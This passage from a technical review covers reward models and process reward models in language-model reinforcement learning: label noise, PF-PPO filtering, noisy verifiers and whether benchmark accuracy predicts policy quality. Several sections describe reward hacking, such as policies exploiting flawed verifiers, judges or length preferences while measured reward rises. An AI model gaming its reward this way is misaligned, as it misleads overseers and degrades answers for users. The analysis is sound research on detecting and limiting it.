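| Ding and colleagues: SCAN and a judge | 100,000 | 70.3% | 60.8% |

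The two projects used different policies and test problems, so only rows from the same project are comparable. The gains in best-of-8 are smaller than those in F1, but they show that better step labels can improve selection. Xie and colleagues' untreated labels were so bad that choosing among eight answers with the model trained on them was less accurate than taking the policy's single most likely answer (72.7%). Part of their gain may come from the scoring rule. They averaged the scores of all steps, which may suit a model trained on raw Monte Carlo labels as poorly as multiplying them does.

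The equal-size test is better evidence for SCAN than its headline result, a rise in F1 from 19.9% to 59.1%. The 19.9% is the score of the untrained base model when prompted to find errors, not of a process reward model trained on noisy labels. SCAN's selection of problems lowers noise partly by avoiding hard ones. On human-checked solutions, this selection reduced the noise in one language model's labels from 52% to 29%. But dropping the problems a model rarely solves also removes the examples from which a process reward model could learn the most about them.

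Ding and colleagues explain that Monte Carlo labels still select good answers because the labels come from final outcomes, which gives them a strong signal about whole solutions even when they put the error in the wrong place. Their largest SCAN model matched the final Qwen model in best-of-8, at 70.1%, although its F1 was 59.1% and the Qwen model's was 73.5%. SCAN treats every step as correct when a solution's final answer is right, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect wrong steps in those solutions.

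The best-of-8 ranking also depends on which policy wrote the answers. With answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the Qwen reward model chose correctly 55.4% of the time. EurusPRM-Stage2, which derives its step scores from labels on whole solutions, reached 57.4%, although its F1 was only 31.3%. With answers from a Qwen policy, the Qwen reward model scored higher, at 70.1% compared with 69.2% for EurusPRM-Stage2.

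Results on tool-using agents are consistent with this. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that language models with higher accuracy on final results usually had higher accuracy on steps too, but some with similar final accuracy differed markedly on steps. Using outcome judgements first and step judgements second improved best-of-8 selection for every policy tested, so the step judgements added information that the outcome judgements lacked.

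### Selecting solutions by reliability

Monte Carlo labels contain a rough measure of their own reliability. A step from which 15 of 16 continuations succeed is more likely to be correct than one from which a single continuation does, although both get the hard label "correct". Li and colleagues used this to filter 565,000 solutions to problems with images, in which only 3.6% of steps had the label "wrong". They scored each solution by

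$$\big(p(1-p) + 0.05\big)\,R,$$

where p is the share of its steps labelled correct and R is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. The first factor favours solutions with both correct and wrong steps. The second favours reliable "correct" labels.

A solution with three correct steps out of five scores 0.23 if R is 0.8, but only 0.03 if R is 0.1, because its "correct" labels are then based on rare successes. A solution with no wrong steps and an R of 0.95 scores 0.05, because it has no errors to learn from.

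On a benchmark with human labels for every step, a process reward model trained on the best 10% of solutions by the combined score had an F1 of 65.5%, compared with 62.9% for a random 10% and 65.1% for the full set. Choosing the best 25% by R alone gave 62.8%, less than a random 25% (63.4%). A filter that maximises label reliability can therefore do worse than no filter, because the most reliable solutions tend to contain few mistakes. The combined score also gave the highest best-of-16 accuracy, averaging 38.4% over four test sets for the selected quarter, compared with 37.1% for the random quarter and 37.0% for all the data.

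*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, keeps all the data and trains the process reward model to predict both the chance of success from a step and how certain that estimate is. The model learns to assign a high probability to the observed count, such as 5 successes out of 16, so it doesn't have to treat 5/16 as the exact chance of success.

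This produced the opposite pattern to the Qwen team's filter. Best-of-16 accuracy rose by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average, depending on the base model, while F1 for step errors changed by between −0.6 and +1.2 points. One would expect this pattern from a better estimate of value rather than of correctness. The gain doesn't come from the training method alone, because the selection rule also changed. The new model could penalise solutions with many uncertain steps, which the standard one could not.

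Another way to estimate reliability is to check whether several labellers agree, but agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges. If every pair had this correlation, averaging all ten judges would reduce random error only about as much as averaging three or four independent ones.

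*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check. Its process reward model scores reasoning about how suppressing one gene affects another. Each step's label is the majority vote of an LLM judge, run with three different prompts, and Monte Carlo estimates from several language models. The method sorts steps into four groups by whether the labellers agree on the step and whether they agree on the 20 most similar steps. It then picks solutions that bring the four groups close to equal shares, rather than keeping only the most reliable group. All the labellers are Qwen3 models, so they may well share errors that neither check can detect.

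When the filter kept 100,000 of 351,000 solutions, best-of-8 selection reached a final-prediction F1 of about 64.5% on a cell type left out of training, compared with 64.0% for the full set. With a different policy, the full set did better, reaching 70.6% compared with 68.4% and 69.7% for two versions of the filter. The filter therefore seems to save data with little loss in selection performance. But Chan and colleagues wanted step scores because a model that guesses the right answer from an invented biological mechanism can mislead researchers. They tested only final answers, so their results don't show whether the filtered model is any better at catching such mechanisms.

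## Filtering responses while the policy is being trained

Developers can also filter the policy's answers during reinforcement learning, after the reward model has scored them and before the policy is updated. This changes what the policy learns and can also change the reward curve, the plot of average reward that developers monitor during a run.

### What dropping answers does to the reward curve

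The four answers about the blue sky scored 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, an average of 0.55. If a filter drops the two lowest before the software computes the average, the curve shows 1.05. The jump appears as soon as the team switches the filter on, before the policy has changed. A filter that keeps only the best and the worst answer would lower the curve to 0.45.

Dropping whole groups of answers can hide a policy's progress. When all the answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, their rewards don't differ and GRPO has nothing to learn from, so dynamic sampling discards the group. Suppose a policy always fails on four prompts out of ten, solves another four half the time and always solves the other two. Its average reward is 0.4, but the remaining groups average 0.5. If it later always fails on only two prompts, solves four half the time and always solves four, its true average rises to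 0.6, but the remaining groups still average 0.5.

The order of filtering and normalising also affects learning. With all four answers, the standard deviation is 0.57, so GRPO gives the answer that scored 0.9 an advantage (the normalised reward) of +0.62 and makes it more likely. If the filter drops the two lowest answers first, the mean rises to 1.05 and the same answer gets an advantage of −1, which makes it less likely. Normalising first and filtering afterwards makes both remaining answers more likely, but doesn't train the policy to avoid bad ones.

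Filtering can still be worthwhile, because one bad score distorts the advantages of the other answers in its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives an example of four answers to a request for a short tip. One unreliable high score lifts the group mean to 9.0, which leaves a good answer with an advantage of −0.15 and the answer with the unreliable score with +1.66. Unreliable scores are hard to identify. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) filters answers without using the reward. It estimates how training on each answer would affect the policy's fit to a set of human-preferred answers, and keeps those with a positive effect.

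### PF-PPO

PF-PPO (Policy Filtration for PPO) filters responses by their reward. Zhang, Shen and colleagues based the method on an observation about a reward model for code (*Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, ICML 2025). They had a policy write ten answers to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, then grouped answers with similar rewards and computed the share of correct answers in each group. Over ten repetitions, this share was stable for high and low rewards but varied for moderate ones.

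Some of that variation is unavoidable, since the share of correct answers in a sample fluctuates more when the true share is 50% than when it is 95%. But a moderate reward does say less about whether an answer is correct, so it is reasonable to train on fewer such answers. PF-PPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, five in the coding experiments.
2. The reward model scores and ranks them.
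3. A rule chooses which answers to train on. "Best-random" picks the top answer half the time and otherwise one of the rest at random. "Best-worst" picks the top answer half the time and the bottom one otherwise. "Best-of-N" always picks the top answer.
4. PPO updates the policy on the chosen answers as if they were ordinary samples. With best-random and best-worst, these are two of the five on average.

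To choose the filtering rule, Zhang and colleagues group answers with similar rewards and fit a straight line that predicts each group's share of correct answers from its average reward. They then calculate R², the share of variance the line explains. A team can compute R² before an expensive training run, but only on problems with known solutions or tests. For the starting policy, R² was 0.886 without a filter, 0.922 with best-random, 0.952 with best-worst and 0.454 with best-of-N.

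R² depends partly on how spread out the rewards are. Suppose correctness equals the reward plus noise whose variance is 1 at every reward. If the rewards also have a variance of 1, R² is 0.5. If a filter keeps only the extreme rewards and so raises the variance of the rewards to 4, R² rises to 0.8, although the reward model is no more accurate at the extremes than in the middle.

In practice, the rules with a low R² performed worst, but R² did not predict which of the others would do best. Zhang and colleagues compared eleven variants of PPO on HumanEval. The three with an R² below 0.8 solved 75.8% to 80.5% of the problems, and the other eight solved 80.8% to 82.9%. Best-random solved the most, although this comparison lists its R² as 0.841, the lowest of the eight.

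### Coding and mathematics results

These are the shares of problems that a policy with 6.7 billion parameters solved on its first attempt. MBPP is a set of basic Python problems, and the LeetCode set has 160 competition problems.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| PPO, one answer per prompt | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
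| PPO, all five answers | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-of-N | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0%, which match relative improvements over the best earlier scores. The fairest baseline is PPO on all five answers, which best-random beats by 2.7, 0.9 and 3.2 percentage points. These gains amount to about four problems on HumanEval and five on LeetCode. Each score is the best of five epochs, but luck is a less likely explanation because both best-random and best-worst beat the baseline on all three benchmarks.

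The comparison does not control for the number of answers used in training. PF-PPO trains on two answers while the baseline trains on five, and fewer updates alone might limit reward hacking. Training on two of the five answers, picked at random, would have shown how much the choice of answers matters.

Best-of-N would raise the reward curve on filtered answers the most, but it produced the worst policy of the three rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO needs bad answers for contrast. They also plotted reward separately for filtered and unfiltered answers. On HumanEval, PF-PPO reached about the same reward as PPO on all five answers, but more of its programs passed the tests, so the reward curve would not have shown the improvement.

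For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on Chinese primary-school problems and tested it on two benchmarks, Ape210K and CMATH. They compared ordinary PPO with best-random under three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Ape210K, PPO | Ape210K, PF-PPO | CMATH, PPO | CMATH, PF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 84.1% | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Check against the known answer | 82.1% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
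| Both combined | 83.9% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 94.2% |

In the mathematics experiments, PPO had only one answer per prompt. In the coding experiments, increasing the number of answers from one to five without any filter raised scores by 1.2 to 4.6 points, so much of the mathematics gain could come from using several answers per prompt. PF-PPO also helped when the reward came from checking responses against the known answer. Such a reward should contain little noise, so PF-PPO probably does more than remove noise. In a test of one larger model on many tasks, where the baseline again had one answer per prompt, PF-PPO gained 2.3 points on logic and 1.1 on mathematics but lost 0.2 on code.

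### What the value network learns

PF-PPO trains the value network only on the answers that remain after filtering. In the paper's breakdown of compute, the value network and the policy each get two training passes for every five answers.

The critic therefore learns the average reward of the filtered answers rather than of all the policy's answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the policy solves a problem 20% of the time. Among five answers, the best has a 67% chance of being correct and the worst has almost none. Best-worst filtering keeps these two, so the critic learns a value of about 0.34 at the start of an answer. For a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time, it learns about 0.66.

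A critic trained on filtered answers gives a suitable baseline for the answers that PPO is training on. Its predictions would be a poor estimate of how often the policy succeeds, so a team shouldn't use them to judge the difficulty of prompts or to guide a search. The team also can't compare this critic's explained variance with that of a critic tested on unfiltered answers.

### Choosing prompts with a critic

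A critic can also filter prompts before the policy writes any answers. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this on six language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. At each training step, a simple critic used the policy's internal representations of 24 mathematics problems to predict how often the policy would solve each one. GRPO then trained the policy on the six problems with predictions closest to 50% and on two others chosen at random.

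The study is unusually careful because the team gave all methods the same limit on generated tokens, wrote down its hypotheses before the runs, and repeated the main comparisons with dozens of random seeds. The filter raised accuracy on held-out problems by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scoring the candidates takes time, so at equal training time the gains were only 1.0 and 0.5 points. The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. Training on eight candidates picked at random from the same 24 did not produce the same gain, so the improvement came from the choice of problems.

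The filter raised the share of groups with mixed rewards by 8 to 19 points in every setting, including those without a gain in accuracy, so avoiding groups in which every answer gets the same reward doesn't explain why only some settings improved. The average difficulty of the candidates was a better predictor of improvement. The critic's mean prediction was 0.42 and 0.40 for the two models that improved, and between 0.54 and 0.70 in the settings without a gain that the team used to form this explanation.

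Choosing problems with a predicted success rate near 50% shifts training towards easier problems when most candidates are too hard, and towards harder ones when most are easy. To test this, Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at problems with a predicted success rate of 25%. Accuracy was 2.8 points lower than with the 50% target on one model and 1.0 point lower on the other, and the gain disappeared on both. Five of their six advance predictions held, but four of those five were predictions of no gain, and the only gain they predicted outside the Qwen family did not appear.

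Most of the filter's early lead disappeared as training continued. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the lead peaked at 2.6 points after three sixteenths of the token budget and shrank to 0.8 by the end. When the team trained Qwen3-0.6B for twice as long, the lead fell from 1.9 points to 0.5, which is within the margin of error. Early in training, the hardest problems produce only wrong answers and no update, so skipping them avoids wasting samples. As the unfiltered policy improves, it probably starts to solve some of these problems and wastes fewer samples.

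A better learning rate helped about as much as the filter. With Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate brought unfiltered GRPO level with filtered GRPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting at double the rate and lowering it to zero left unfiltered GRPO only half a point behind. A comparison that stops early, or uses a baseline that learns too slowly, can therefore make a prompt filter look more valuable than it is.

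Dynamic sampling scored 1.8 points lower than no filter at equal token counts, because the policy has to generate the answers before the method can discard them.

### Two results on noisy correctness rewards

Rewards for correctness can also be noisy, because answer keys and verifiers are sometimes wrong. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much this noise matters.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems whose answer keys were all wrong answers written by the same model. They had removed keys that were in fact correct or doubtful, which made up 16.4% of an earlier version of the data. The resulting policy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on three groups of competition problems than one trained on correct keys.

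The policy trained with wrong answers in its key had a 149% higher average reward during training than the policy with correct keys. If the policy with correct keys averaged 0.20, for example, the other would have averaged about 0.50. The model already tended to give those wrong answers, so it earned rewards easily by repeating its own mistakes.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and, with some probability, flipped every unit test result for all 16 answers to a prompt. Up to a flip rate of 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the score without flips, and at 30% it was two points lower. The margins of error are wider than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

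The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhu and Kang | Plesner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics | Short Python programs |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3 8B |
| Noise | The model's own wrong answers as the key | Inverted test results for a whole group |
| Repetition | Same error every time the prompt appears | New random draw every time |
| Noise rates | 10% to 100% | 5% to 50% |
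| Reward | Right or wrong | Share of three tests passed, with a penalty for missing code |
| Final test | Accuracy on public benchmarks | Average test score on 90 problems |

The type of noise probably explains a good deal. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, four share one wrong result, and the last two are wrong in other ways. With a correct key, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73. Inverting the rewards for the whole group reverses every sign, so at a flip rate of 20%, a correct answer's average advantage is 0.8 × 1.73 − 0.2 × 1.73, or +1.04, and the policy still learns in the right direction. If the key instead contains the shared wrong result, the four answers that match it get +1 and the correct ones get −1 every time the problem comes up.

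The comparison also depends on the noise rate. With 10% wrong keys, Zhu and Kang's policy lost only 1.5 points, which is compatible with the small losses in the coding experiment. At 50%, their policies lost roughly 3 to 7 points, since half the keys were still correct, but the best score in the coding experiment fell by 30 points because the test results had become random.

Plesner and colleagues also found more harmful kinds of noise. Flipping 10% of individual answers, which changes their order within a group, lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When Qwen3-4B judged the programs instead of the tests, the best score was 0.704, and the policy then got worse while the judge's reward kept rising. Most of these variants were run only once or twice.

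*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) varied the type of error while keeping the task and models fixed. The task was adding and subtracting decimals. Random errors mostly slowed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also mostly slowed it, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Accepting every answer that contained the word "Certainly" stopped improvement early. When the word was "python" instead, the policy learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

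The choice of model could also contribute. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute the apparent conflict between the two papers to the kind of noise. But they also describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only about four points when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%. No experiment has yet applied both papers' types of noise to the same model and task, so we can't say how much the noise and the model each contribute.

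Filtering by reward would not catch the errors that Zhu and Kang studied. PF-PPO favours the answer with the highest reward, which in Zhu and Kang's set-up is one that matches an incorrect answer key. Two of the five alternative algorithms they tried include dynamic sampling, and neither recovered the lost accuracy. Correcting the labels did help in another experiment, on translating questions into database queries. The researchers checked 600 human-written examples by hand and corrected 372. Across five larger models, policies trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

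## Whether higher reward-model scores lead to better answers

Making a reward model more accurate is worthwhile only if it improves the policy's answers. Large gains in accuracy usually do. The small gains that most filters produce improve answers less reliably, and their effect depends on whether the reward model is used to select answers or to train the policy.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising answers against a reward model affects their quality. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its labels. When they optimised answers against a proxy, both models' scores rose at first. Then the large model's score fell while the proxy's kept rising, which is known as reward hacking.

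Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the reward model overrates so much that these answers always get the highest score. They would hardly affect pairwise accuracy on a test set. Best-of-16 would pick one of them about 1.6% of the time, but reinforcement learning could teach the policy to use the phrase in every answer.

Best-of-N sampling can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, although a penalty for moving away from the starting policy slows the change.

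### The two RewardBench 2 experiments

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict success in both uses. For selection, Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example answers, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including mathematics, code, factual questions and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87, so benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in those results.

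That is a strong result, but the 113 reward models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When stronger policies wrote the answers, so many of the 16 were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

To test the reward models in training, the team ran PPO on the same policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and DPO on the same preference data raised it to 60.3. The two result columns below use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared only within a column.

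| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's own family, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

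Very inaccurate reward models produced poor policies, but above a benchmark score of about 50, higher scores did not lead to better PPO results. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score was also the best at selecting answers, but PPO with that model raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. PPO with a reward model that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark raised the average by 6.1 points.

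Each PPO result comes from the best checkpoint across several training settings. This is reasonable for comparing the best result possible with each reward model, but it hides any decline later in a run. The similar results in the first row therefore don't show that the nine reward models are equally resistant to over-optimisation.

### Why selection and training differ

In best-of-N the policy stays the same, so the reward model only scores the kind of answer the policy already writes. During PPO the answers shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly. A reward model can therefore rank the first batch of answers well and still be wrong about the answers the policy writes 500 steps later.

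The prompts matter for a similar reason. The two reward models in the last row of the table were trained on Skywork prompts, but the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a more severe version of this problem in *Nemotron-Cascade*, an Nvidia report on training reasoning models. They found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse. They solved this by training the policy on a subset of the reward model's training prompts.

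It is less clear why the base model matters. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, so the mismatch in the third row is mild. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reran those reward models with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In a separate test on 977 prompts, they found that reward models tend to score answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards answers like Llama's, which need not be better. The team didn't test this explanation, and only three reward models support the finding.

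The same failure appears on other benchmarks. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 16,038 human preference pairs from the Arena platform and 2,555 prompts with known correct answers and 32 sampled answers each. To link benchmark scores to answer quality after training, the project trained policies with nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the policies' answers. Human votes are better evidence than an LLM judge's verdicts, but the policies learned through DPO from a fixed set of answers, so the reward models never scored answers from a policy that had begun to exploit them.

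The three Llama-based reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs matched about 63% of PPE's human preferences, as many as the best of the nine models in the first row. A team that checked them against those preferences would therefore have had no warning either.

### Similar accuracy, opposite results

Two reward models can be equally accurate for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they pick the better answer. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks a sympathetic answer over a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. A policy trained with this reward model could raise its reward by adding bullet points.

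Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model prompted to judge pairs. The "wrong reason" columns give the share of correct choices whose stated reasoning missed the actual reason for the preference.

| Test pairs | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
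| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. Average reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science, code, instruction following and general chat kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but collapsed with RRM-32B. The team could not have identified the failing run from the reward models' benchmark accuracies or the reward curves.

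The measure of wrong reasons may count some valid reasons as wrong, because there can be more than one good reason to prefer an answer. The measure also relies on Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference reasons and to judge whether a reward model's reasoning matches them. For two of the three benchmarks, Gemini wrote the reference reasons knowing only which answer was supposed to win.

Lai and colleagues then correlated benchmark results with the average score of the trained policies. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of pairs with both the right choice and a matching reason. Much of this difference comes from the one run that collapsed, which used RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy was thus a fair guide to which of the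 six would train a better policy, but it did not identify RRM-32B as the model that would ruin one, which is arguably more important to know.

A further experiment changed only the training of the reward model. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a reward model in two ways. One version earned a reward for every correct choice, and the other only if its reasoning also matched the reference. They then trained policies with both versions and with the original Qwen3-8B:

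| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs | Policy's average score | Policy's score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 58.1 | 64.8% |
| Trained on choices alone | 89.2% | 57.6 | 58.3% |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 89.8% | 59.7 | 64.2% |

Training on choices alone raised the reward model's accuracy by 6.5 points but left the policy slightly worse. The lower score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is the most reliable part of this result because each answer is either right or wrong. The policy had scored 67.6% there before this training, so training with each of the three reward models made it somewhat worse at mathematics while improving its chat.

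### Larger reward models and longer answers

Reward models can also reward length by mistake. Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 preference pairs, and used each to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. The reward models' accuracy on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%.

Training with the smallest reward model led the policy to write longer answers, which raised the reward. The policy's Arena-Hard score was much higher without style correction than with it. With the largest reward model, answer length stayed stable and the style-corrected Arena-Hard score was the highest. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was also about 3 points higher than with the smallest reward model, while results on code differed by no more than one point.

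Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores generally led to poor policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always lead to the best policy. They suspect that gains above about 90% matter little and that resistance to reward hacking matters more.

A rise from 92.0% to 95.2% removes 40% of the errors. If those are the errors in which style outweighs substance, this small gain could make a considerable difference to training. The experiment can't separate this from other effects of model size, since a larger model may also be better at scoring unfamiliar answers, which RewardBench doesn't test.

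### What accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a mistake's effect in training depends on how often the policy generates the misranked answers and how their scores compare with the average.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked this out for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. Each possible answer y has a number z_y, its logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. If what the policy learns about one answer doesn't carry over to others, training changes the logits at the rate

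$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) its reward and V the policy's current average reward.

**Reward variance.** Suppose one reward model scores the four answers about the blue sky 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.3, while another scores them 0.12, 0.09, 0.04 and −0.03. Both models have the same pairwise accuracy, but the policy's logits change ten times more slowly when it is trained with the second. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* If a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, the policy learns slowly even if the model ranks them accurately. A less accurate reward model that spreads the scores more widely can produce a better policy in the same time.

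The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates terrible answers from decent ones gives a wide spread of scores to a weak policy's answers and a narrow one to a strong policy's. This is one reason no single benchmark score can predict how well a reward model will train every policy. GRPO's normalisation removes a uniform difference in scale like the one above, but it magnifies the noise in the scores when the true differences are tiny.

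Reward variance may also help explain why the policies of Lin and colleagues improved although their reward models' pairwise accuracy did not.

Some reward-model mistakes are harmless. The average score of the four answers is 0.55. If a reward model swaps the scores of the two worst answers, 0.4 and −0.3, its accuracy on the six possible pairs falls from 100% to 83%. But both answers still score below average, so training correctly makes both less likely.

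A mistake about an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first, because the rate of change is proportional to the answer's probability. Shang and colleagues prove this for a limited period of training, and the maximum probability they allow for the answer shrinks exponentially as that period gets longer. An overrated answer that does no harm in a short run can therefore come to dominate the policy's output in a long one, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

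**Helpful mistakes.** Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 10% of the time, and a bad one (−1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.8. The logit of the excellent answer rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, and after that training changes it little.

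If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the excellent answer scores above average, and the policy moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the answers have nothing in common. If the mediocre answer resembles the excellent one, learning to give the mediocre answer can help the policy learn to give the excellent one.

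The effect also appeared in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on requests with two formal requirements, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while with the stricter reward it learned both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the half points worked and the stricter reward failed.

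### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to design a better measure. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a reward model for ranking a pair wrongly if the losing answer still scores below the policy's average. Suppose the policy's average on a prompt is 0.55 and the reward model scores the labelled winner 0.1 and the loser 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would not make the loser more likely. If the loser scored 0.9, both measures would count a mistake. For a prompt x with one winner y⁺ and K losers, the condition for a correct result is

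$$\max_{k \le K} r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{ r(x, y^+),\ \bar V(x) \big\},$$

where V̄(x) is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The measure needs these samples, so it has to be computed separately for each policy. This costs much less than a training run.

To test harm-aware accuracy, the researchers trained four small language models by reinforcement learning with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in ArmoRM's score better than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave results closer to those of the best possible choice than choosing by ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

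Accuracy was still a poor predictor of improvement. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 for every version of the measure and was negative in some settings. The experiment treated a reward model as the truth, which is an obvious weakness, but the trends were similar when a GPT model compared the answers instead. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the training run, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar prompts.

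### Benchmarks that predicted trained policies

Some benchmarks do better. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a benchmark made from 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. It covers everyday knowledge, values, safety and language, and the reward model must pick the one appropriate answer out of four. They then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by GRPO with 17 different reward models and tested the policies on three other cultural question sets.

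CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (a correlation of at least 0.77). Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of the original RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10%. GPT-4o helped create CARB's prompts and also graded two of the three tests, which could have strengthened the correlation. The third test has known correct answers, so preferences shared by the benchmark and the grader can't explain the result there.

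This experiment started from the same policy as Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, and its reward models were built on various base models. A benchmark can therefore still predict policy results in some cases where the reward model and the policy have different base models. CARB may have predicted the results because it tests the skill that the policies needed, whereas RewardBench 2 and M-RewardBench average over many skills. The published analysis doesn't separate reward models by base model, so it doesn't show how much the mismatch matters.

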